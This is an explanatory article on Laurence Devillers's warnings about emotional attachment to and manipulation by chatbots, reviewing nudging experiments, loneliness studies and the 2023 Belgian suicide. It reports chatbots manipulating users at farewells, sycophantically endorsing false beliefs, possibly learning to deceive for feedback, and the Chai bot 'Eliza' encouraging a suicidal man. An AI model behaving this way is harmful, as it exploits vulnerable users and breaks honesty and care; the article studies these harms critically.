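# Laurence Devillers's warnings on manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots

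## Who is Laurence Devillers, and what has she warned about?

Laurence Devillers is a French professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University who studies how machines detect and imitate human emotion. Her central claim is that machines that imitate empathy can lead people to become attached to them and then steer their behavior. She argues that this is easier because the makers released these machines to the public without preparing people for them. She was making similar arguments years before ChatGPT.

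Devillers came to the subject as an engineer. Her doctoral thesis, defended in 1992, used neural networks to recognise speech. She then built spoken dialogue systems, notably for the French railways, and in 2000 she began to model the emotions in people's voices. According to Sorbonne University's portrait *Laurence Devillers*, she turned to ethics in 2016, when she started asking what systems do with the emotions they detect. She described this turn on 25 October 2018 to deputies preparing a revision of France's bioethics law. In the Assemblée nationale's record of the session, *Audition de Mme Laurence Devillers* (2018), she says that she left her laboratory "indignée" (indignant) because researchers paid too little attention to the ethics of what they were building.

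She now heads HUMAAINE, a research chair on affective interaction between humans and machines at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. She has also sat on the CNPEN, the national pilot committee for digital ethics, which advised the prime minister on chatbots. She presides over the Blaise Pascal Foundation, which explains mathematics and computing to the public. Explaining machines to the people who will live with them is also a good part of what she asks for. Polytechnique Insights' profile *Laurence Devillers* lists four books for general readers: *Des robots et des hommes* (Plon, 2017), *Les robots « émotionnels »* (L'Observatoire, 2020), *L'IA, ange ou démon ?* (Cerf, 2025) and *Vivre avec l'IA* (Denoël, 2026).

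### Machines that imitate feeling

Devillers works in affective computing, the study and building of machines that detect, interpret or imitate human emotion. The field began at MIT in 1997. She told the deputies that a system first detects emotion in a person's behaviour, then interprets it to tailor its answer to that person, and finally adds emotional expression to the answer. Her examples of that last step were "I love you" and "You are wonderful".

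None of this requires the machine to feel anything. In *L'IA affective, de nouvelles avenues pour la santé*, a one-page article for the Quebec review *Relations*, Devillers (2020) wrote that the modelling captures only the outward expression of emotion and that the machine has no feeling, desire, pleasure or intention. The machine doesn't have to model emotion well, either. Devillers said in 2018 that affective computing was not working at all well, and in 2020 she still found its performance unconvincing, but she added that these mediocre models provoked surprising behaviour in people.

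One form of that behaviour is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because it talks like a person. ELIZA was a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It mostly rephrased users' statements as questions, as a psychotherapist might, and people confided in it anyway.

Devillers speaks of projection or anthropomorphism instead, and she means something wider. Put the same software into a piece of furniture, a shiny R2-D2 and a humanlike body, she told the deputies, and the humanlike machine will seem the most intelligent. After her first book, people wrote to her about their robot vacuum cleaners and asked what the robot was thinking when it stopped in the middle of the living room. A vacuum cleaner does not talk, so talk cannot be the whole explanation. Hers was movement: people take a thing that moves seriously, and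 project human desires and abilities onto it. (A chatbot on a phone does not move, of course. There, speech has to do the work.)

Companion apps, chatbots sold as friends, partners or confidants rather than as tools, exploit this most directly. Replika is the usual example. In *Replika-Effect*, Pediconi, Brunori and colleagues (2025) describe it as a program that recognises and responds to emotions, so that users can develop a personal connection with an avatar. The British magazine Prospect (2025) groups it with Nomi and Character AI, which offer lonely people emotional support at any hour, "even romance and sex". Replika's basic version is free, and its maker, Luka, earns money from subscriptions that unlock further features, so it gains when users keep coming back. In an interview about social robots published by the CNRS, the speaker said that most of these machines come from companies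 that want stronger attachments in order to secure their market share and exploit users' emotions commercially.

Companions and tools overlap more than the definition suggests. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Users of both liked humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance, and qualities no human can offer, such as constant availability and unlimited tolerance. Some used Replika for help with writing. This overlap makes it hard to limit a warning about companion apps to those apps, which matters for Devillers because she rarely distinguishes companions from tools herself.

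### Remedy and poison

Devillers told deputies at the 2018 hearing that artificial intelligence is a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for a substance that can be medicine or poison, and that she had built her career on making useful machines for the common good. She had also tested emotional machines in many experiments with elderly patients at the Broca hospital in Paris and in retirement homes. She said such robots can greatly help withdrawn people with a degenerative disease. She also thought doctors working with such devices could learn more about coma and about how stroke patients recover their memory.

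The 2020 article explains the medical case in more detail. A conversational agent on a phone or speaker can listen to a patient, answer and alert the doctor. Emotional robots can assist people, stimulate them mentally and monitor conditions linked to old age, depression or autism. Neither the article nor the hearing gives figures for these benefits, so they are an expert's expectations, supported by some direct observation.

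Her position is awkward because the patients who stand to gain most are also the ones she worries about most. The article lists isolation, dehumanisation and manipulation as important risks and calls for ethical oversight, especially where users are vulnerable. In Sorbonne University's profile of her, she calls the systems "incredibly beneficial for people who are depressed or losing their autonomy", and in the same sentence speaks of the manipulative power of objects that call you by your first name and claim to love you.

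At the 2018 hearing, the rapporteur, Jean-Louis Touraine, suggested that connected devices might, a little like pets, reduce loneliness and antidepressant use. Two years later, Devillers used the same comparison as a warning that people might become attached to affective machines as they do to a pet. A pet comforts its owner largely because the owner is attached to it. If machines comfort people in the same way, people cannot have the comfort without the attachment.

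### From companion robots to chatbots

In 2018 Devillers was concerned about companion robots and voice assistants. She told the deputies that she would soon live among objects that track her, read her emotions from cues too subtle for her to notice, and perhaps pursue strategies towards her, whether to look after her health, advise her politically or sell her something. She called this an amplified form of "manipulation douce" (soft manipulation) and linked it to nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or paying them. She said Amazon had filed a patent for a system to detect the emotional state of sad and isolated people and use targeted marketing to supply them with substitutes for human company, which she found unbearable.

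Her most vivid example was Gatebox, a Japanese device that shows a hologram of a pretty young woman. The hologram gives its owner advice, calls him "darling" and sends him text messages when he leaves for work. Devillers pointed out that it did not detect emotions; it was merely present, and the owner projected his feelings onto it. She compared the result to games that cut children off from the real world once the children have become dependent on them. This is close to what people now call emotional dependence on a chatbot, which means relying on it for comfort in a way that the user finds hard to give up and that harms the rest of their life.

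Devillers used the word "attention" for what Gatebox captures. In TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions*, Tara Steele, who directs the Safe AI for Children Alliance, describes a shift from exploiting attention to exploiting attachment. Devillers's vocabulary made the same shift early, from "attention" in the 2018 hearing to "attachment" in the 2020 article.

She had also imagined a companion robot helping someone. In an undated talk, Université Paris Cité's *Machine affective et robot compagnon*, she plays a patient in 2020, then still in the future. The patient has lived for six months with a conversational robot prescribed for her severe depression. It detects her emotions and answers with empathy. She calls it "a sort of guardian angel" and is much better. Devillers then steps out of the role and says that companion robots will need moral rules, which someone will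 have to build in.

Devillers published *Les robots « émotionnels »* in March 2020 and debated the subject that summer with Serge Tisseron, a psychiatrist who had just written a book on talking machines. April's transcript of the debate, *Le robot, mon ami ?*, is dated July 2018, but the host mentions the Covid lockdown and Devillers's book of "last March", which puts the recording in the summer of 2020. Tisseron described American soldiers who grew depressed when their mine-clearing machine was damaged, who asked for military honours for a machine beyond repair, or who insisted on getting the same one back, with the same serial number. Devillers objected that these were remote-controlled objects and not robots. She complained that frightening stories make people forget what the machines can really do, which at the time was not much.

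She also countered his observations with her own. In her sessions with care home residents and with disabled people, young and old, she had seen little confusion between machine and human. People projected feelings onto the machine on purpose, as a small child does with a teddy bear or a man with his car. She thought this changed once the object could talk back, because it could then manipulate people, and she said she was now studying the power of speech to manipulate through her research chair. But she said she had not found many people who were taken in.

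Tisseron replied, partly in a later addition to the transcript, that people will come to feel as familiar with these machines as with their own family, and will stop looking critically at what the machines get them to do. He thought confusion was the wrong thing to look for, because people will not mistake the machines for humans. This seems right, and it is compatible with everything Devillers had seen in the care homes, since a person can know that Replika is software and still be unable to give it up. Devillers agreed completely with Tisseron that connected speakers were not for children under three, and probably not for those under six.

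Her reassurance was also conditional. She said the systems were not intelligent enough "at the moment", and that a user could learn to unmask one by leading it into nonsense. Her article of that spring likewise said that conversational agents were still far from able to converse and share ideas. The condition no longer held after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Even so, her comments on the early ChatGPT were fairly calm. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), an article by Alliance VITA, a French association that campaigns on bioethics, quotes a line from her column in *Le Monde* asking readers to acknowledge the technical achievement while understanding the limits of such systems. In *Pourquoi le site Internet ChatGPT facilite-t-il la triche des élèves ?*, an undated newspaper interview about pupils who cheat with the program, she worried about fake news, since ChatGPT can produce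 misleading text as well as accurate text. She opposed a ban and wanted people of all ages to learn what such tools are for and where they fail. In both sources the danger is error, and attachment does not come up.

In its description of Devillers's *L'IA, ange ou démon ?* (March 2025), the publisher says that conversational agents will become our imaginary friends and guardian angels, that chatbots like ChatGPT will know everything about our private lives, and that they will change how we love, "for better and for worse". The wording is the publisher's, but Devillers had used the image of a guardian angel in an earlier talk. There it was a robot prescribed to a depressed patient, while the 2025 description applies it to general-purpose chatbots that anyone can open on a phone without a doctor's involvement.

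*Vivre avec l'IA* followed in 2026, and on 4 December of that year Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel, released an interview with her. Its title, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* ("Without safeguards, we are heading for major risks"), quotes her (Jourdin, 2026). In his introduction, Jourdin asks whether AI can escape its creators, whether machines will become more intelligent than humans, and who will hold power in a world that AI dominates. These questions go well beyond chatbots and attachment. They also contrast with the 2018 hearing, where she dismissed superintelligence as an absurdity, but they are Jourdin's questions and do not show that she has changed her mind. She had already asked about safeguards in the 2020 article, wondering which ones anybody would develop now that machines with no emotions were taking up more and more room in daily life.

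## How does she think a chatbot wins attachment and steers people?

Devillers has explained different parts of how chatbots win attachment and steer people, mainly at the 2018 hearing and in a November 2025 DirectIndustry interview, *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*. In her account, the system detects signs of emotion in a person's voice or text. It responds with imitated empathy and repeats the person's own words, which makes the person feel understood. The person attributes feelings to the machine, comes to trust it and grows attached. The company behind it can then use that attachment to hold the person's attention, sell them something or change their mind.

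In an invented example, Claire, who lives alone, writes to a companion app late one evening that she is worn out and that nobody at work notices. Those words are enough for the app to produce a reply suited to sadness. It replies that being worn out is hard, that it is harder when nobody notices, and that it is glad she told it. Apart from the statement that it is glad, almost everything in the reply comes from what Claire typed, but she reads it as coming from someone who understands her situation. She starts writing more openly, and within a few weeks she is telling the app things before she tells anyone else. One night she types that she is going to bed. The app replies that there was one more thing it wanted to say, and the next day it offers her a paid version with voice calls.

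This can happen without anyone at the company wishing Claire harm. It also doesn't require a separate emotion detector like the kind Devillers described in 2018, because a language model learns from human writing what sort of reply usually follows a sad message.

Other French researchers have described much the same sequence. COMETS (2024), the ethics committee of the CNRS, wrote that machines claim to detect emotions and display feelings of their own, that users then think them conscious and benevolent, and that an illusion of closeness and trust leads to a bond. The committee saw benefits in such bonds as well as a danger of dependence and manipulation. (Psychologists still dispute the word "attachment": a review of 12 studies, reported by Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, found meaningful bonds but no proof of attachment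 or addiction in the clinical sense.)

### Echo and agreement

When DirectIndustry asked about manipulation in elections, Devillers first cited a test by a British think tank in which, by her account, ChatGPT relayed material from Russian networks three times as often as its rivals. She then described a different kind of manipulation, saying that the newest versions of ChatGPT, some of them closer to human empathy, were reputed to be the worst because "they use confirmation bias". She said they pick out the user's key words and repeat them, so the user feels understood "when it's just the machine echoing your words".

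She compared this with ELIZA, whose technique came from the psychologist Carl Rogers. A Rogerian therapist reflects a client's statements back so that the client can examine them. Devillers argues that the technique also creates a bond, and that a machine can use it to capture attention and attachment. The comparison is a good one, because ELIZA was so simple that its intelligence can't explain why people confided in it.

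"Confirmation bias" is a less apt term for this echoing, because it normally refers to people's habit of favouring evidence for what they already believe. A chatbot can also repeat someone's words without confirming their belief, a distinction Devillers doesn't make. If Claire writes that her sister hates her, a chatbot could ask whether her sister has ever said so, which echoes Claire but leaves the belief open. If it agreed that her sister must hate her, it would also strengthen the belief.

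Sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with and flattering its user, explains the second reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, trace it to training, in which developers adjust models towards the answers people prefer, and people like to hear that they are right. One update to GPT-4o made the chatbot so sycophantic that it put users off. According to Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy*, it called people geniuses, endorsed their conspiracy theories and praised the supposed invention of a perpetual motion machine. The same article reports a warning from UC Berkeley researchers that models optimised for positive feedback may learn to ingratiate themselves, deceive users or even encourage self-destructive behaviour to get it.

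French-speaking clinicians have since made a similar case. In *Complaisance, mimétisme* (Cadot, 2026), three psychiatrists describe a "spirale d'amplification" (amplification spiral) in which sycophancy, mimicry and personalisation together can turn a shaky idea into a certainty. They list mimicry and sycophancy separately, which seems better than Devillers's single label. According to the headline of *Chatbots et santé mentale* (2026), a Daily Science article featuring the clinical psychologist Zoé Dewinter, a person who always hears that they are right doesn't move forward. This harm is different from dependence, although the same pleasant replies could produce both.

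### Her group's experiments on nudging

Devillers has tested how machines steer people herself. Her laboratory worked with economists at RITM, Paris-Sud, on a project about the influence of talking machines. RITM's page on the project, *Bad Nudge-Bad Robot?*, describes devices such as Google Home as "very obscure" and neither regulated nor evaluated. The work continued under her HUMAAINE chair, with a €595,084 grant from the French National Research Agency. RITM says the aim is to try nudges on more and less vulnerable groups and develop tools for evaluating those nudges.

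The first experiment, reported in *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots* (Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues, 2020), took place in a private primary school. The team, which included Devillers, recorded 91 French-speaking children aged five to ten as each talked with a humanoid Pepper robot, an adapted Google Home speaker or a human. The children played a game about social preferences, meaning how far people weigh what others get against what they get themselves, and the partner tried to shift their choices with indirect suggestions. Both the robot and the speaker influenced the children more than the human did.

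This result is striking for anyone worried about children and chatbots, but it is fragile. The team called it a first result, and its summary ranks the partners without giving the size of the gap. All the children came from one school, and persuading a five-year-old is very different from persuading a ten-year-old. If the team divided the children evenly, only about thirty met each partner. The experiment was also meant to collect recordings for a future system that would detect a user's state and adapt its nudges to it. Ali Mehenni's doctoral thesis, *Nudges in human-machine interaction* (2023), went on to model an agent capable of such personalised nudges, so part of the research involves building a small version of what Devillers warns about.

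An independent experiment from 2018 also found that children yield to robots. Gizmodo reports that when 43 children aged seven to nine sat with robots that gave wrong answers, they gave the same wrong answers nearly 75 per cent of the time, whereas adults did not conform. Belpaeme, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2018) that children see a robot "as a character". He thought a robot might usefully persuade a child to eat fruit, but worried about what would happen once there was money to be made. His team did not compare robots with human peers for the children, so the primary-school study is the only evidence here on whether a machine sways a child more than a person does.

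Devillers's group got a different result with adults in a pilot by Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues (2022), *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions*. In it, 49 people rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt ecological habits such as driving an electric car, heard a nudge for or against each habit, and rated it again. The early results suggested that a machine could influence people as much as a human could. However, the six groups had about eight people each, and the study compared conversation partners by the spread of the changes in ratings, which shows that answers moved but not in which direction.

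The larger study two years later, *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans* (Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers, 2024), recruited 98 adults, annotated the conversations of 73 and covered seven habits. In this study, the human partner significantly shifted ratings on four habits, and the robot and smart speaker on two each. No partner significantly shifted ratings on eating less meat, making cleaning products at home or taking the train.

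Most of the significant shifts followed nudges that played on emotion. A warning that pesticides from French green beans could enter the body changed people's ratings sharply, while a line praising them as among the most responsible citizens did not. That fits Devillers's emphasis on emotion, though not on flattery. (The participants already rated ecological habits highly, so praise had little room to work.)

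Kalashnikova and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were unbalanced and that many volunteers came because they cared about the environment or robots, and they want another round of recording before any firmer analysis. Two further problems seem at least as serious. Everyone heard nudges of some kind, so part of the change may come from answering on paper first and aloud afterwards. Also, counting the habits that changed by a statistically significant amount with each partner doesn't directly test one partner against another.

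Either age or the machines may explain why the adults and the children differed. The robot and the speaker followed a script and could not answer questions, and participants lost interest in them. Chatbots that can argue back do much better. Goethe-Institut reports that in controlled discussions at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne, AI systems were nearly twice as effective as humans at winning people over. The nudge experiments are therefore fairly weak evidence of how persuasive a chatbot is in 2026, and they probably understate it.

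### When the user says goodbye

None of these experiments involved a company with something to gain. De Freitas and his co-authors provide the strongest outside test of the commercial step in her argument. They studied the moment when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. Users did so in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. A company that earns money from time spent in the app can use a farewell as a signal that the user is about to leave.

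The researchers first audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies overall contained emotional manipulation. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. De Freitas says in Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the overall figure was much higher than the team expected.

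The team then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a purpose-built companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table includes results from both experiments.

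| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm, in words | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

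All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages; time in the chat rose about sixfold at most, to just over a minute and a half. People who received the hint stayed out of curiosity, and some of the others wrote back out of anger. Enjoyment did not explain the longer chats. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. The hint was the most effective at keeping people in the chat and made them no more likely to want to quit, so a company could use it with little risk to its reputation.

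This confirms Devillers's point that companion apps put emotional pressure on users at a moment when it is effective. But it fits less well with her view that steering follows from attachment, because these participants had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen. A teasing email subject line works in much the same way, without any attachment. Guilt, the emotion one would most expect from real attachment, explained none of the effect, perhaps because the conversations were too short to produce any. The experiments did not test people who have spent a year with the same companion, as many Replika users have, and that is the case Devillers worries about.

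The audit also cannot show that anyone designed these replies. A model trained on human dialogue and romantic fiction might produce a clingy goodbye on its own. Flourish's clean record suggests that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to, but others may have reasons not to. TIME quotes Google DeepMind researchers who wrote in October 2025 that how humanlike an AI appears is "just a design decision", and that developers have many commercial incentives to make it seem more human. Serge Tisseron, the psychiatrist who debated companion robots with Devillers, now speaks of an economy of attachment in Élucid's *« Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux »* (2026).

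### Does it matter whether the machine understands?

When Devillers warns about chatbots, she often also says what they lack. She told DirectIndustry that a person can be in despair and the machine "won't understand that at all". In the same interview, she said language models have no understanding of the world and no sense of context, so they would remain reactive and be "incapable of producing an action plan". She put her hopes in other designs, such as JEPA, Yann LeCun's attempt to build systems that predict what happens next in the world instead of the next word.

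Her prediction about plans no longer holds. A year later, agents built on language models routinely plan and carry out software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is a reason to be less confident in her other claims about what such models cannot do, since she drew them from the same premise.

Her claim about distress is harder to judge because "understand" can mean at least two things. If it means feeling some of what Claire feels, or caring what happens to her, a fluent reply doesn't show that the machine does either, and Devillers may well be right. If it means telling despair from tiredness and responding appropriately to each, chatbots can do it to some extent, and "not at all" is too strong. Devillers herself assumes they can do a little of this, because the first step in her account is picking up emotional cues. Rosalind Picard, who founded affective computing,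 told TIME that people can build systems with emotional intelligence without settling whether AI has emotions.

The warning about attachment holds either way, because it depends only on the user feeling understood. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) likewise finds that fluent and apparently empathic replies lead people to treat a model as more than a tool. Well-informed people can respond this way too. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick recounts how the biologist Richard Dawkins, who keeps up with the philosophy of consciousness, gave Anthropic's Claude the text of a novel he was writing and found its understanding "so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he declared it conscious.

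Steering people can take even less understanding. The replies in the farewell experiment were fixed sentences, the same for everyone who received them, and the software did not need to understand anything about the person to keep them in the chat. If Devillers is wrong on this point and machines do come to understand distress better, companies will have more ways to steer people, which would make her warning stronger.

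However, a chatbot that supports depressed patients and alerts their doctors, as she hopes, does have to recognise despair. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small share of companion-app users disclosed a mental health crisis and the chatbots often gave inadequate or even harmful answers.

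## Does the evidence show the harm she describes?

The evidence shows only part of the harm Devillers describes. Many people form bonds with chatbots, and some chatbots have failed users who were thinking of suicide. Researchers have found that heavy users tend to be lonelier and more dependent than light ones, but they haven't shown how often a chatbot makes someone dependent, or whether heavy use causes loneliness.

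Devillers made her most direct claim about harm in the November 2025 interview with DirectIndustry, while arguing that the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, treats chatbots too lightly. She said that "we've seen children commit suicide using these systems" and that emotional dependence had also developed. She did not name any child, product or study.

Dependence is the harder of the two to check, because people use the word for very different things. Dolan sets out the distinctions that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors draw in their 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. A person who is attached in the strict sense wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on the security they provide to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out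 the rest of life, or carrying on despite real harm. Someone who chats with Replika every evening because it cheers them up may fit neither description.

Devillers worries mainly about children, older people and lonely people. (A French commission on generative AI seems to consider everyone vulnerable, judging by the title of CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, "AI: all vulnerable".) The evidence differs a good deal between the three groups.

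### Children

In 2020 Devillers agreed with Tisseron that connected speakers were unsuitable for small children. By 2025 she was speaking of dependence and deaths. She told DirectIndustry that children need to be taught about these tools so they can avoid manipulation and choose freely before they reach adulthood.

Children and teenagers do use chatbots for company. UNC Media Hub's *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens* cites a survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media, in which 72 per cent of US teenagers had used AI chatbots as companions. Nearly one in eight had sought emotional or mental-health support from them. The second figure is much closer to what Devillers fears, since the first includes anyone who tried a companion once out of curiosity. Neither figure measures how many teenagers would find it hard to stop.

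SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an Uppsala University experiment that Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published in September 2026. Children aged six and eight chose who would answer each of 21 questions, either their own mother or father, on a smartphone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT, speaking from an iPad in a lively voice. When the question was about interpreting another person's behaviour, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing, the children chose ChatGPT more often than their parent.

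This supports one of Devillers's premises. Her own group had found that a robot and a smart speaker swayed primary-school pupils more than a human did, and the Uppsala children were willing to consult a machine even about other people's feelings, which one might expect a parent to understand better. But the experiment measured only whom children ask, and a child might choose the machine many times in an afternoon without coming to depend on it. A six-year-old might also pick a talking iPad just because it is new.

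To test her claim about dependence, researchers would have to follow children for months. They could hardly assign eight-year-olds to use a companion app for a year, so they would need to compare children who already use one with similar children who don't. There is little work of this kind. Colombain (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle générative*, reports that the risks for children and adolescents are still poorly known, under a headline saying that people underestimate them. If the risks are poorly known, it is hard to be sure that people underestimate them. Devillers has good grounds for caution about children, but when she says that "we've seen" dependence develop, she can point to worrying cases but not to a measured rate.

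### Older people

Devillers has more direct experience with older people than with either other group, and she speaks more hopefully about them. In an undated interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Il faut tracer une limite claire entre l'humain et le robot*, she said that a machine simulating empathy can help patients with neurodegenerative diseases feel less anxious. It can detect simple signs of emotion, such as the slow, low-energy speech and silences that tend to accompany depression. She admitted that age makes emotion harder to detect. When she tried to teach a system to recognise smiles on older faces, wrinkles made the expressions vary widely from person to person.

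In the same interview she rejected some Japanese scientists' aim of making companion robots that people could mistake for humans, and asked for a clear line between robots and humans. Her worry is partly about physical safety, and she has warned that older people might risk their lives to help a robot. She has said they need to understand that a robot doesn't suffer when it falls over.

Devillers's own observations suggest that most care home residents know a robot does not understand them. Her team tested the humanoid robots Nao and Pepper, which detected emotions and adapted to them, with about fifty residents whose average age was 85. The residents reacted with curiosity and amusement. They thought the robot could detect some of the things they did, but not that it understood them.

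That is somewhat reassuring, but none of the residents was under legal guardianship, so the tests probably missed many of the people least able to keep the difference in mind. The robots also dated from before 2018 and could barely hold a conversation. A resident who found Pepper amusing in 2017 might respond differently to a chatbot that remembers her late husband's name and asks about him each morning.

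Hardly anyone seems to have measured what such a chatbot does to older people over months of use. Research on care robots is a poor substitute, because a robot that behaves like a pet has little in common with a language model that discusses one's marriage. Impram told Dolan that physical presence, responsiveness and flexible conversation create different conditions, which is why the review separates robots, scripted chatbots and newer generative chatbots.

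Devillers bases her fears and hopes for older people mainly on her own experience and on reasoning from how the machines work.

### Lonely users

Devillers fears that machines will make lonely people more isolated. In her 2020 article, she asked how to prevent isolation and a poorer social life as people interact more and more with machines that simulate empathy.

The largest experiment on this question is a four-week randomised trial that researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in March 2025. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. In every mode and type of conversation, people who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. According to the French-language site Aruco, people more prone to emotional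 attachment were more likely to feel lonely while using the chatbot, and those who trusted it more tended to become more dependent.

These findings are weaker support for Devillers than they appear to be, although the one about trust fits her account of how people come to rely on a machine. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let participants decide how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one leaves people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. The randomized comparisons gave small and mixed results. Personal conversations, for instance, left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also tended to make them less dependent.

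Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas, whose team ran the farewell experiments, found with other colleagues that talking to a companion app eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a longer study, the relief recurred over a week of use.

A two-week experiment that the Catalan newspaper Ara describes had less favorable results for the chatbot. One group talked with a chatbot called Sam, a second received a daily reminder to write a diary, and a third talked with a randomly chosen fellow participant. Loneliness fell in all three groups. It fell most among those who talked with a fellow participant, and by about the same amount in the chatbot and diary groups.

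The diary is a useful comparison because it can't flatter anyone or pretend to care. If writing one works as well as talking to Sam, then much of the comfort may come from putting one's troubles into words, and the imitated empathy may add little. That would weaken the medical case for emotional machines, which Devillers has made herself. It is also some evidence against the claim that chatbots deepen isolation, at least within two weeks. (Loneliness may have fallen partly because people who join such a study at a low point tend to recover anyway.)

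Researchers in Norway followed 25 Replika users for twelve weeks in a study published in 2022. The Quebec news site Pieuvre reports that the users had started out of curiosity, loneliness or a wish for emotional support, and that they grew attached over time. The relationship then soured for some of them, and ten of the 25 had broken it off by the end. People were evidently attached enough to describe a break-up, but their attachment didn't prevent those ten from leaving. We can't tell from the study how hard the other fifteen would have found it to leave.

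Users have tended to speak well of companion chatbots. In 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University surveyed users and non-users of Replika. The users said the relationship was good for their social lives, while the non-users expected such a relationship to be harmful. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because Replika was much worse at conversation then. Like most surveys of current users, it also probably missed people who had quit because the app harmed or bored them.

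Dolan gives another example, a survey of students who used Replika. Ninety per cent reported loneliness, and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This could mean that the chatbot helps lonely people, fails to cure their loneliness, or keeps them lonely, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

This survey is one of the 12 original studies in the review by Impram and colleagues, which found bonds but no proof of attachment or addiction. The review has its own weaknesses. The team interpreted the studies instead of pooling their results, does not present its list as exhaustive, and had to check every source again because the records of the original database search had not survived. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. Still, the team seems right in its main complaint, that researchers often wrote "attachment"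 or "addiction" when they had measured something milder.

Devillers doesn't usually speak of addiction in the clinical sense, and a person can rely on a chatbot in a way that harms their life without meeting the criteria for a disorder. The review doesn't rule that out. Dolan also cites a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as humanlike, which is roughly what Devillers would predict. Her claim that people bond with chatbots has good support. Her claim that some become dependent is likely to be true, given how many people use chatbots, though nobody knows how many are dependent. The data don't establish that chatbots make lonely people lonelier, and some of the experiments suggest the opposite.

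### The deaths

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a health researcher in his thirties, the father of two young children, had taken his own life. In the article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), his widow, who remained anonymous, said that he had become anxious about the climate about two years earlier. He read everything he could find on the subject, withdrew from his family, became very religious and came to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence could save the planet. Six weeks before his death, he began talking to "Eliza", a character on the companion app Chai.

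La Libre saw the conversations. The chatbot almost always agreed with his reasoning, never contradicted him and seemed to feed his worries. When he asked about his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. It told him that he loved it more than he loved his wife, and that he would live with it in paradise. He proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. In their last exchange, it asked why he had not killed himself sooner if he wanted to die. According to Belga's *We will live as one in heaven*, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him.

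His widow said she was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and his psychiatrist agreed. The founder of the company behind the chatbot told La Libre that his team was working to make it safer. Belga reports that users who express suicidal thoughts now receive a message directing them to prevention services.

Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI, though many people remember this as a death involving ChatGPT. The confusion began early, when La Libre's article first described a chatbot "using ChatGPT technology". The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* correctly names GPT-J in its text despite the title. Mieke De Ketelaere, the Belgian AI expert who put the widow in touch with La Libre, reproduces a later version of the newspaper's article in *Chatbot Eliza my analysis*, and that version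 also names GPT-J.

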